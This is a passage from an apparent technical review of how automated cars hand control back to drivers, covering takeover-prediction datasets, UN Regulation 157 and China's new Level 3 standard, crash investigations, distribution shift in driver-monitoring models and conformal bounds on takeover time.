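Some takeovers have a visible cause. In the first ADAS-TO paper, Wang and colleagues picked out 285 critical cases in which the car was less than 3 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead at its current closing speed, or was following it by less than 0.8 seconds. They gave a vision-language model frames from 5, 3 and 1 seconds before the driver acted, along with measurements such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. In 59.3 percent of the cases, the model found a useful visual cue, such as brake lights or a red traffic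 light, at least 3 seconds before the takeover.

The researchers see potential here for earlier warnings, but the figure comes from asking the model to look for early signs in clips they already knew had become critical. They had no comparison clips in which the drive continued normally. Brake lights and red lights are common in city traffic. If similar cues appeared in just 10 percent of ordinary three-second blocks, a system that reacted to all of them would raise 120 false alarms an hour.

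Wang and Zhou compared episodes that ended in a takeover with episodes that didn't. In all of them, an assisted car was closing in on the vehicle ahead. Their main measure is *looming*, the inverse of the time to collision, so a time to collision of 8 seconds gives a looming of 0.125 per second.

They first fitted a formula for human braking to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle. For any moment before a takeover, they could then use the car's situation one second earlier to calculate the looming a typical human driver would have reached. *Excess looming* is the amount by which the actual looming under automation exceeds that value. Each additional 0.01 per second of excess raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20 percent. For example, if the formula predicts 0.105 and the actual value is 0.125, the odds are about 45 percent higher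 than with no excess.

The full model also used speed and other features of the approach, but none of the driver's inputs. Across 1,887 episodes with 308 takeovers, its AUROC was 0.765. Without excess looming the AUROC was still 0.756, so most of the performance came from the basic measures. With a threshold that raised an alarm in 5.3 percent of the comparison episodes, the model detected 48 percent of the takeovers, and it detected 29 percent at least one second before the automation switched off.

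Traffic therefore gives some warning of takeovers caused by traffic. This is compatible with BATON's result, because BATON mixes these takeovers with those made for turns, stops and other reasons. In ADAS-TO, Wang and Zhou identified 2,031 takeovers, about an eighth of all the clips, in which the car was still closing in on a vehicle as the automation switched off. If BATON has a similar mix, only about a dozen of its 92 test cases for anticipation are of this kind.

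Wang and Zhou's percentages cannot be converted into false alarms per hour, because the researchers sampled the comparison episodes instead of analysing continuous driving. Some alarms may also have come just after the driver began to brake, but this should matter little in most cases. In about two thirds of the takeovers they analysed in detail, the driver started braking or steering before the automation switched off, but the median gap was 0.08 seconds. A detector that waits for the driver's action would have almost no time to help in a typical takeover in this sample.

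In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 cases in the same recordings, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation was off. The driver was already braking by then, but the car needs time to slow down. The recordings can't show whether the automation would have done better if left on.

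In many takeovers, the most dangerous moment comes after the automation switches off. A label that ends at the switch-off would miss that moment, which is a reason to judge takeovers by the seconds that follow.

### Takeovers on request in a real car

Most of the takeovers in these datasets did not start with a request, so none of the datasets can show how long drivers take to respond to one. For *Predicting Take-over Time for Autonomous Driving with Real-World Data*, Rangesh, Deo and colleagues (2021) requested the takeovers themselves and recorded the drivers in a Tesla Model S.

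The "real-world data" in the title came from a test track in Iowa, according to Greer and colleagues from the same laboratory. They write that the recordings show more than 100 people, with Autopilot holding the lane at 30 miles per hour and no traffic around. Drivers did tasks such as texting, reading, counting coins or sitting with their eyes closed. Autopilot then switched off at the same moment the car asked them to take over. Drivers therefore had no time budget, which would tend to make their responses faster than in a Level 3 car that keeps driving for several seconds after asking the driver to take over.

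Cameras recorded the driver's face, hands, feet and upper body, and a recurrent network predicted the takeover time from these observations. Recordings of takeovers by distracted drivers are expensive to collect, so Rangesh and colleagues enlarged the training set artificially. Models trained on the enlarged set did better than those trained on the original data alone.

Rangesh and colleagues also propose that the car compare the predicted takeover time with the time to collision, and pass control only if the driver can respond before the collision. Otherwise the car would deal with the hazard itself, for example by braking. This is one of the few proposals that combine the driver's state with the road ahead in a single decision, and it needs a generous margin. If the predicted takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the hazard is 3 seconds away, a driver who takes just over half a second longer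 than predicted will be too late. Even a correct prediction would leave only half a second to steer or brake.

A quick response may also be a poor predictor of the driving that follows. Greer and colleagues measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane and how much its speed changed in the five seconds after each request. Drivers who had been texting or had their eyes closed tended to change speed more than attentive ones. But slower takeovers went with only slightly larger speed changes, and takeover time was not correlated with how far the car strayed from the lane's centre. The researchers call the link inconclusive, partly because some drivers braked to a stop, which counts as a large change of speed but is harmless on an empty track and may even be sensible.

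The laboratory also recorded three drivers doing similar tasks in slow traffic on Californian freeways for about ten hours. A passenger watching the road triggered 295 takeover requests. Each time, the driver looked up and put their hands on the wheel, but the car kept driving itself because the researchers considered a real transfer unsafe in that traffic. For future road tests, they suggest a second driver with a separate set of pedals.

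## What production cars do and what regulations require

A Level 3 car sold to the public must actually transfer control between itself and its driver, which the researchers on the Californian freeways avoided, and regulators have written rules for how it does so. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

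The first version of the regulation took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The amended version, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h, but cars going faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by themselves during a safety stop. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

### Checking that the driver is available

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car must issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

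The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must treat her as unavailable unless at least two signs have each shown, within the last 30 seconds, that she is available. The regulation's examples are blinking, eye closure, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver operates. Manufacturers choose the signs and must justify their choice to the testing body with documented evidence.

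The table gives the time limits in the order in which an unresponsive driver would meet them.

| Situation | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than two signs of availability in 30 seconds | Warn the driver at once |
| Warning continues for 15 seconds | Issue a takeover request, if it has not already done so |
| 4 seconds after the request | Have escalated the request, with a vibration or similar signal unless the car is stationary |
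| 10 seconds after the request | Earliest moment to begin a safety stop |

If a driver fainted just after showing both signs, a car that used every time limit in full would begin to stop 55 seconds later, after travelling about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. The automation is still driving during this time, so the delay matters mainly if the automation meets something it cannot handle. The regulation also lets the car judge the driver unavailable sooner.

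These signs show that a driver is awake and able to move. A driver absorbed in a tablet game still blinks and shifts her head, so she would count as available. This is consistent with Level 3, which allows her to look away from the road, but "available" in the regulation is a much weaker condition than the driver readiness that researchers in this field try to measure.

The same check applies to turning the automation on. The automation may start only after a deliberate action by the driver, who must be belted in and available. The car must also be on a permitted road, in conditions the system can handle, with no relevant fault. These are fixed tests applied in sequence, and the automation does not start if any of them fails.

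### From the request to a standstill

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car has to send the request early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. The regulation sets no distance, but its other limits imply one. The car must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop, and should then aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s²:

distance = speed × 10 s + speed² ÷ (2 × 4 m/s²)

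The distance needed is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 525 metres at 130 km/h. It could be shorter if the car slows down during the request, as the regulation allows, and would be longer if the car braked more gently.

The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or other events it could not have known about in advance. It must also do so immediately if a fault prevents it from meeting the regulation.

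While the takeover request is active, the car keeps driving, and its screens must stop showing films or other entertainment. The new standard from ISO (2026), the international standards body, similarly requires Level 3 motorway systems to keep driving for a time after the request.

The driver can take control by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, she can also take control just by taking hold of the wheel, if the car confirms that she is attentive. One sign of attention is enough, such as looking mostly at the road ahead or looking at the mirrors.

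Judging by Kuehn and colleagues' simulator times, ten seconds is enough for most highly distracted drivers to take control, but many would do so before checking what was behind them.

If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and stops where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes safely. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. The driver can still take over while the car slows down, which from 130 km/h takes at least 9 more seconds at the braking limit. If the car has a severe fault, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

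### How the traffic enters the rules

None of these checks requires the car to weigh the driver's state against the traffic. Traffic is relevant under two general clauses, which say that a request must not endanger anyone and must leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving. Taken literally, the second clause calls for judging transfer suitability, because how much time is sufficient depends on the driver and the road. But the regulation gives no method for determining that time, so a manufacturer could use a learned model or one generous fixed time.

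An imminent collision can also delay a takeover. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the collision, the car makes an emergency manoeuvre and may keep control until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision. These rules protect against the most dangerous takeovers, but they apply only when a collision is seconds away.

The sequence is also odd because the car must ask the driver to take over after it has judged her unavailable and its warning has had no effect. The request makes sense as a way to rouse her before the car stops, but it can also startle her into acting. A driver who wakes, grabs the wheel and brakes hard takes control without having to pass the attention check that applies when a driver only holds the wheel.

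### China's mandatory standard

China issued its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and its industry ministry announced it on 4 August. The standard applies from 1 July 2027. In the ministry's wording, Level 3 systems must have a function for monitoring the driver's ability to take over. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European industry, describes this as monitoring "driver readiness to resume control".

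Sun Hang, who helped draft the standard, told the Xinhua news agency that the car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat and belted in (唐, 2026, *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*). It must also judge the driver's ability from at least two indicators, such as closed eyes or a lowered head, over periods of no more than 30 seconds.

As Sun describes it, this judgement depends only on the driver, so the same eyelids and head angle would give the same result on an empty road and in front of a crowded junction. Its structure is close to that of the UN rule, with two indicators and a 30-second limit. However, a lowered head is an awkward indicator for Level 3, because the driver could be asleep or could be reading, which Level 3 allows.

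The missing traffic judgement may matter more in China than under the UN regulation, which does not allow automated driving on roads with pedestrians and cyclists. 贝壳财经's *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026), a news report on the draft sent for approval in June, says Level 3 systems must be able to cross junctions other than roundabouts. Sun adds that the tests include electric bicycles. A driver who takes over near a junction has far more to understand than one on a motorway, as the kantSaar researchers recognised.

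The Chinese standard seems stricter than the UN regulation about what happens if nobody takes over. According to Sun, a Level 3 car should aim to stop at the roadside, where it won't block traffic. The UN regulation accepts a stop in the lane when the car can't safely reach anywhere better.

Accounts of the Chinese standard also mention a 10-second limit, but its meaning differs from the UN one. Under the UN regulation, the car may begin to stop no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, and this limit does not determine who is to blame. Ji Xuehong, an academic quoted in 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), reads the Chinese standard as making drivers responsible for an accident if they have not taken over within 10 seconds of the request. It is risky to rely on this reading, because the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes a September 2026 opinion of the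 Supreme People's Court under which compensation depends on the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law.

### What carmakers have disclosed

Level 3 cars were still at an early stage in 2026. China gave two models conditional approval in 2025, and Ji told 蔺 (2026) in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that he expected larger numbers between the second half of 2026 and 2027. 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) explain in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* that the rules for China's road pilots require a safety officer in the driver's seat. Takeovers recorded in those pilots would therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary owner behaves after watching films for half an hour.

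Volkswagen plans to put Level 3 in customers' cars in China in the second half of 2027. Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* describes the AI model that will do the driving, which is meant to anticipate other road users. Volkswagen is developing the model with the Chinese firm Horizon Robotics. The article gives no details of how the car will monitor its driver.

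General Motors is testing a system that will let drivers look away on motorways, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reports that test vehicles covered more than five million miles on US roads in eight months. The vehicles have cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), with backup steering, braking and power. These details do not show how the car will decide that a driver is ready to take over, or how well any driver has taken over.

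GM's product chief, Sterling Anderson, denies that this is Level 3. He wants a system that can operate safely without continuous supervision, and he wants to avoid the levels that depend on a human being ready to take over. If GM succeeds, a driver missing a takeover request would matter much less. But reports on the original 2025 announcement said that people would still have to drive on exit ramps and in complex city traffic, which would require planned takeovers.

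Three kinds of technology may be described to buyers as "driver monitoring". A seat or belt sensor detects only whether the seat is occupied or the belt is fastened. An eye-tracking camera usually relies on a learned model to find the eyes, but a fixed rule can then decide how long they may stay closed. A suitability model would assess the driver together with the traffic and the time available. The UN regulation does not require a suitability model and, by Sun's account, neither does the Chinese standard. The plans that Volkswagen and GM have announced do not show that their cars will have one. Openpilot's built-in predictor runs in ordinary cars, but it estimates whether the automation will disengage, not whether it should.

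### What a crash record can prove

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. The crash shows how little a driver-monitoring system may detect before a driver fails to take over. A Tesla Model X using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steered out of its lane into the area where a motorway divides and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour. The driver did not brake or steer away.

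The car monitored its driver by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. During the nearly 19 minutes Autopilot was on, the car gave him two visual warnings and one audible warning to hold the wheel, all more than 15 minutes before the crash. In the last minute it detected his hands three times, for 34 seconds in total, but not in the last 6 seconds.

A model that relied on hand contact could easily have rated this driver as fairly ready half a minute before the crash. The investigators concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The phone's records showed that the game was active, but not where he was looking or whether he was holding the phone. The wheel sensor's readings were also ambiguous, because the sensor may not detect a hand resting lightly on the wheel.

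The record shows what the sensor detected and when, and that the driver did not try to avoid the barrier. It cannot show that a camera would have saved him, or how often this pattern of hand contact precedes a crash. Measuring that frequency would also require data on the drivers who showed the same pattern and arrived safely.

Autopilot also gave him no takeover request, because it did not recognise that it was steering towards a barrier. Even a perfect model of the driver would therefore not have prompted a transfer. The UN regulation requires a Level 3 system to recognise every situation in which it has to return control, and all the checks on the driver depend on that recognition.

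### Fixed rules or a learned judgement

A fixed rule is easy to audit. An inspector can leave the driver's seat, time the car's response and get the same result the next day. The driver can also learn the rule, so she knows why the car is warning her. It takes thousands of test takeovers to show that a learned model rarely fails, and those results may not hold after the model is retrained.

Fixed rules also don't need to be as precise, because the car can stop if the driver does not respond. A driver who needs 12 seconds instead of 10 can still take over, since the safety stop has only just begun. This argument is strong on a motorway with a wide, empty shoulder but weaker where the car would have to stop in a live lane.

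The case for a learned judgement is that drivers need different amounts of time to take over. In the earlier worked example, 10 seconds was enough for the attentive driver but not for the distracted one, yet both would pass a test based on blinking and head movement. With a model that also took account of the traffic, the car could prompt the distracted driver to take over before it reached a busy merge, while she still had time to look around.

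A fixed limit can even delay a cautious response. The UN regulation allows an immediate safety stop for a severe fault in the car, but makes no such exception for the driver's condition, even if a camera shows beyond reasonable doubt that the driver is unconscious. The car must first ask the driver to take over and wait 10 seconds before it begins the stop. It may slow down during the wait, but if it stayed at 130 km/h it would travel another 360 metres.

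The two approaches can work together if the fixed rules set the minimum and the learned model can only add precautions. The model could bring a planned request forward or slow the car for a distracted driver, but could not approve a driver who had failed the availability check. Wrongly judging a driver ready would then do no more harm than using the fixed rules alone, provided that engineers did not relax those rules because they trusted the model. Wrongly judging a driver unready would still be a problem, because drivers may learn to ignore requests that come too early.

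## How the models fail when the road differs from the training data

Engineers test a learned model on a limited set of drivers, cars and roads before it goes on sale. Owners then drive through fog, lend the car to older relatives and get used to its warnings. These are forms of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. Under such a shift, a model can become much less accurate while its predicted probabilities stay as close to 0 or 1 as before.

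### Three ways the road can differ

The inputs can change while their meaning stays the same, which statisticians call *covariate shift*. For example, wearing a woolly hat doesn't make a driver less attentive, but it makes the cabin camera's images unlike those in the training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives changes in light and weather as typical causes.

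The frequency of unsuitable moments can also change. Suppose 10 percent of the takeovers in the training data went badly, but 30 percent do on a new owner's commute because it has more busy merges. If good and bad takeovers each look the same as before, the correct probability follows from

new odds = old odds × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

where odds are the chance of a good takeover divided by the chance of a bad one. A model that gives a merge a 0.985 chance of going well should now give it about 0.94. Without the correction, the car would approve a takeover that falls well short of the 0.980 threshold used earlier.

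Finally, the correct output for the same inputs can change, which is known as *concept shift*. For example, the mirror glances described earlier were associated with low readiness in the staged clips that Kazemi and colleagues used, but with high readiness in Deo and Trivedi's road recordings.

In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) trained six compact networks to tell whether an eye is open, a task that is part of many driver-monitoring systems. The networks reached a macro-F1 of 0.957 to 0.979 on new people from the same collection of near-infrared images, but 0.207 to 0.777 on a second collection filmed in natural surroundings.

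The new frames looked different from the training images, and the share of closed eyes fell from 45 percent to 4 percent. The label had also changed from closed eyes to blinks, so the drop in score can't be attributed to the camera alone. Always answering "open" would have scored 0.489 on the new frames. The worst network scored only 0.207, so it must have classified more than 70 percent of open eyes as closed, and a car that relied on it would treat most alert drivers as asleep.

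Only some of these failures have been measured in models that predict transfers or judge readiness. The others are inferences from neighbouring fields.

| Failure | Evidence in transfer or readiness models | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator to road | Inferred | Differences in takeover times and in how automation drives |
| New drivers and cars | Measured | Distraction detection |
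| New weather and light | Inferred | Eye-state detection |
| Groups of people missing from the data | Inferred | Known gaps in who took part |
| Drivers changing their habits | Inferred | Month-long studies of Level 2 cars |
| One cause disabling several inputs | Inferred | Crash investigations |
| A model shaping its own later data | Inferred | The way the data arise |

### From the simulator to the road

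Du, de Salis, Pakdamanian and colleagues all tested their takeover models in simulators, so nobody knows how far the scores would fall on a real road. *Towards Optimal Strategies for Training Self-Driving Perception Models in Simulation* (2021), which is about recognising what is on the road, uses a mathematical bound that separates the possible causes of such a fall. In words, it is

error on the road ≤ error in the simulator + difference between the two settings + combined error of the best single model for both

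Published scores measure only the error in the simulator. Better graphics can make the simulator more like the road, but it is harder to correct for inputs that mean different things in the two settings. In a simulator, a steady heart rate might show that the driver knows she can't be hurt, while on a motorway it might show that she hasn't noticed a lorry. Better graphics won't help if these differences prevent any single model from working well in both settings.

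Simulated automation can also drive more smoothly than real systems. Wang and Zhou review experiments on production cruise control that found delayed responses. In one, all seven systems tested were "string-unstable", meaning that a small change of speed grows as it passes from car to car. Drivers may take over because of that behaviour, but recordings from a simulator contain no such takeovers if the simulated car follows smoothly until a scripted hazard appears.

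Takeover times can also vary much more than they do in the training data. Wang and Zhou cite an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Ayoub and colleagues trained boosted trees on average times of at most 8.7 seconds. Such trees rarely predict far outside the range of their training values, so they would almost certainly underestimate the takeover time of a driver who needs 20 seconds.

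*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) argues that the first three seconds after a takeover are especially risky for trained models, because the driver's mental state is changing fast and the training data may contain nothing like an unusual reaction or an unfamiliar hazard. This argument gives a reason to expect failures but does not measure them.

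### New drivers and unfamiliar cars

BATON has the best direct measurements. The table repeats Wang and colleagues' engagement scores from earlier and adds takeover detection and two other models. All scores are AUPRC.

| Prediction | Model | Unseen drivers | Unseen car models | Later trips, known drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Boosted trees | 0.236 | 0.360 | 0.454 |
| Engagement | Boosted trees with posture | 0.258 | 0.434 | 0.465 |
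| Engagement | Recurrent network | 0.202 | 0.337 | 0.351 |
| Takeover detection | Boosted trees | 0.479 | 0.443 | 0.532 |
| Takeover detection | Boosted trees with posture | 0.514 | 0.452 | 0.567 |
| Takeover detection | Recurrent network | 0.280 | 0.436 | 0.414 |

The boosted trees score nearly twice as high at predicting engagements for drivers in their training data as for new drivers. Some drivers switch the automation on as soon as they join a motorway and others wait for a traffic jam, and a model can learn those habits from earlier trips. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the driver's identity, which here includes the car and its software.

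But the middle column is hard to interpret, because only 4 of the 150 drivers recorded trips in more than one model of car. A test on unseen car models is therefore nearly always also a test on unseen drivers, and should be at least as hard as a test on unseen drivers alone. Yet the trees did much better on it. Wang and colleagues conclude that new drivers are the harder problem for engagements, but the comparison can't separate the effect of new drivers from that of new cars.

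A more likely explanation is that the tests contain different people, some of whom are easier to predict or engage the automation more often. The four drivers with several cars may also have made the test easier if they supplied many of its trips. Two tests made up almost entirely of new drivers differ by 0.124, and whatever caused that difference could also account for part of the 0.218 advantage for known drivers.

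Takeover detection depends much less on the driver's identity. The trees gained only about 0.05 from knowing the driver, probably because pressing the brake produces much the same signal for every driver. The recurrent network gained 0.134, so this stability is specific to the trees. The comparison also covers only takeovers already under way. Wang and colleagues did not publish the same one for anticipating takeovers, where drivers' habits might matter more.

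Research on distraction has a similar problem when the same driver appears in both the training and test sets. *C-DIRA* (2025), which used a public collection of cabin photographs called State Farm, acknowledges that its ordinary split may allow this. It therefore also sorted the images into clusters and held out one cluster at a time. This test is harder, but a cluster might separate bright cabins from dark ones instead of one driver from another. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) cites a network with 96.8 percent accuracy on State Farm, but still calls poor generalisation between datasets a critical bottleneck.

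The camera may also be in a different place in a new car, but Greer and colleagues found that their models of readiness and takeover time still worked across several camera views. *Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* (2025) describes an attempt to adapt an activity-recognition model to both a new view and a new type of sensor at once, without labelled examples from the new set-up. Recognising an activity such as drinking is easier, though, than judging whether the driver could take over.

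### Weather, light and people missing from the data

Researchers cannot use BATON or kantSaar to test whether takeover models fail in rain, because Wang and colleagues collected no weather data for BATON and the kantSaar drives all took place in dry daylight. Wang and colleagues did estimate the time of day for 58 hours of driving, 58 percent of it at night. The driver-monitoring software kept producing output in the dark, though that output could still be wrong.

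The closest evidence on changes in lighting again comes from eye-state detection. Florez-Zela retrained the six networks on the second collection, then degraded the test images with noise, motion blur, and higher or lower brightness. To pass, a network had to recognise at least half of the open eyes and half of the blinks in each of 21 conditions. All six failed, even though they had trained on images from the same source. A network that misses most blinks under motion blur would be unreliable on a rough road.

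Models may also fail for drivers unlike those in the training data. BATON contains no information on age or other personal characteristics, so researchers can't check whether a model works less well for some groups. Du and colleagues' participants were students with an average age of about 23. A model built on their skin conductance and eye movements might give wrong results for a 75-year-old with dry skin and thick glasses, or for a driver whose tremor keeps moving the steering wheel. No study described here has tested a takeover model for this problem, and the overall score would hide it if the affected group were small.

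### Drivers who change their habits

A model can also become outdated as the driver learns how the system works, even if the car, the road and the driver stay the same. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people who were new to partial automation over a month with Tesla's Autopilot. They looked at what the drivers did before, during and after the car's reminders to pay attention.

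According to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a summary from IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, many Autopilot drivers soon learned the timing of the reminders and could respond before the warnings escalated. Some continued their distracting activity, pausing only to make a quick movement to stop the alert.

This changes what the movement means. Suppose new owners are attentive 90 percent of the time, and the wheel sensor detects a hand in 80 percent of attentive moments but only 10 percent of distracted ones. When it detects a hand, the driver is attentive with probability

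(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

A month later, the driver is attentive only 75 percent of the time and has learned to touch the wheel in 60 percent of her distracted moments. The probability falls to 0.80. The sensor still works perfectly, and its readings look more reassuring than before because it detects a hand more often.

Drivers' behavior drifts similarly in other cars. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, describe an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. Late in the trial, drivers were more likely to turn their eyes and hands to something else with the system on than when driving manually. The timing of this change varies, and some drivers are inattentive from their first trips.

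A model trained on beginners can also overestimate how long an experienced driver needs to take over. In the pooled experiments, people took over about a second faster the second time. An owner may get faster at taking the wheel while also becoming less attentive to the road.

These studies concern attention at Level 2, and none tested a takeover model before and after drivers adapted. BATON's later trips don't provide that comparison either, because its median driver contributed only 25 minutes of recordings, too little to show a habit forming over months.

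### When the cause of a takeover also disables the sensors

Low sun can impair the automation, the driver's view and both parts of the suitability estimate (the traffic and the driver) at the same time. It can force a takeover by hiding the lane markings from the car, and it also hides the traffic that the model uses to judge whether the takeover is safe. The driver may be squinting, and if she puts on sunglasses, the cabin camera can no longer follow her eyes.

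Crashes of Teslas running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a camera-only system that needs a supervising driver, show how such failures can begin. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the US road-safety regulator, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. The cars had software to detect when the cameras were impaired, but in the crashes that investigators reviewed, it missed glare, airborne dust or similar conditions, or warned the driver only just before impact.

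Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This error is especially serious for a suitability model because an undetected vehicle makes the road look empty, so the estimated complexity falls when it should rise. The kantSaar system had the same weakness when it could not distinguish an empty road from a broken receiver.

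The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter says the drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in. NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver. At Level 3, both delays would reduce the driver's time budget for taking over.

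Average scores hide this problem, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a traffic model misses a hazard in 1 percent of clear moments and 30 percent of moments with glare. If glare affects 2 percent of driving time but 40 percent of forced takeovers, the two error rates are

all driving: 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

forced takeovers: 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 30% = 12.6%

A test on randomly chosen driving would report the lower figure, although the car needs the model most when the higher one applies.

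Combining sensors that fail in different conditions offers some protection, since glare, for instance, does not affect radar. NHTSA has asked Tesla for material related to an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. A second sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight when the two disagree. The Tesla crashes did not involve a suitability model, so applying their lesson to such models is an inference, though the same mechanism applies directly.

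### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

A car can record how a takeover went only if the takeover happened. Suppose a model gives drivers reading email on empty roads a 0.95 chance of coping, when the true figure is 0.99, and the car requires a chance above 0.95 to transfer control. The car never transfers control in those moments, so it never collects the takeovers that would correct the estimate. If the model overestimates the chance instead, the car's records will include the bad takeovers that result. Retraining on those records therefore corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates.

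The model's own decisions can also make takeovers look safer than they are. For example, if 1 percent of takeovers would go badly in 8,000 easy moments and 15 percent would in 2,000 hard ones, 3.8 percent would go badly overall. A model that blocks takeovers in nine tenths of the hard moments leaves 8,200 takeovers, of which about 110, or 1.3 percent, go badly. Engineers who look only at that figure might conclude that takeovers are safe enough to relax the threshold.

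If the new model has all the information that the old one used, it can still learn the right risk for the moments in its data, though it will have few hard cases to learn from. The problem is worse if the old model used an input that the new one lacks, such as radar. The hard cases left in the data are then the ones that looked safe on radar, and the new model can't distinguish them from other hard cases.

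Drivers partly determine which roads supply takeover data, because they choose when to use the automation. In BATON, it was on for 49 percent of the time the cars were moving. If no driver trusts the system enough to use it on a given road, that road provides no takeovers for a model to learn from.

A related loop arises when a carmaker uses takeovers to improve the automation. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) trains a driving model on recordings of people correcting it. If a person takes over partway through a six-second recording, the first part shows the behaviour that needed correcting, and only the rest shows the correction. The researchers therefore generate alternative paths for the car and score them. They leave other road users on their recorded paths, so a van does not brake when the car cuts in earlier than it did in the recording. If this training works, the easily avoided takeovers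 disappear, and the mix of takeovers will differ from the one last year's takeover model was trained on.

Randomising some transfers can break the loop in which a model's decisions determine the data it later learns from. In borderline moments, when transferring control and withholding it are both acceptably safe, the car could transfer control in a random 5 percent of cases. Counting each of those takeovers 20 times would make them represent all the borderline moments. The car can't do this in moments that look dangerous, so data on those will always be the scarcest.

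### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and lost sensors

One remedy is to detect inputs that are unlike the training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* does this with large networks that have already learned general features of images. The networks turn each image into a list of numbers, and a monitor measures how unusual that list is compared with the lists for the training images. Unlike some earlier methods, the monitor needs no examples of fog or snow in advance.

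A monitor that flags unfamiliar images could catch a fogged lens, but it is unlikely to catch a driver who has learned to touch the wheel just to seem attentive, because her behaviour looks normal. It can also miss a change in how often takeovers go badly, since each image may still be familiar. And it raises alarms about harmless novelties, such as a lorry painted with zebra stripes.

Wang and colleagues trained with whole data streams removed, which prepares a model for a camera that stops working. Glare is different because the camera keeps working but sends misleading pictures. Engineers can also add artificial glare and blur to the training data, but Florez-Zela cites evidence that robustness to artificial damage carries over only partly to natural changes.

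### Personal models and monitoring after release

The BATON scores for known drivers suggest that a model could improve by learning about the car's owner. *Take-Over Time Modeling and Prediction for Conditional Driving Automation* explores this idea with simulator data. Its model assumes that a driver passes through hidden stages of varying length, and updates its estimate of the remaining takeover time as new data arrive. The paper also uses online learning, which adjusts the model after each new case, to study differences between drivers.

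Personalisation helps least with urgent takeovers, because one owner's records contain so few of them. The model could also adapt to bad habits. If a driver's glances at the road get shorter and nothing goes wrong, the model may learn that a brief glance is enough for her. It could then misjudge anyone else who borrows the car.

A manufacturer can also keep checking results after the car goes on sale. Suppose 1 percent of takeovers normally go badly, and the manufacturer investigates whenever at least 16 in 1,000 do. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about 5 percent of the time, and the check would catch a doubling of the rate about 84 percent of the time. A large fleet can easily collect 1,000 takeovers, but if only one in a hundred happens in fog, the same check for fog requires about 100,000 takeovers in total.

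The Tesla investigation shows that finding and correcting such failures can be slow and incomplete. Tesla began developing an update to its detection software seven months after the fatal crash, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for similar crashes, so NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported.

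### A bound on the takeover time

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into a safety margin. It works with any model, including a poor one, which simply gets a wider margin. Take 99 takeovers that played no part in the training and calculate for each

error = measured takeover time − predicted takeover time

The next step is to sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest. If the next takeover comes from the same mix of drivers and situations, its error is equally likely to fall below the smallest, above the largest, or in any of the 98 gaps between neighbours, which makes 100 places in all. In 95 of them, it is no larger than the 95th smallest error. Adding the 95th smallest error to the prediction therefore gives an upper bound that holds 95 percent of the time. If that error is 2.3 seconds and the model predicts 3 seconds, the bound is 5.3 seconds.

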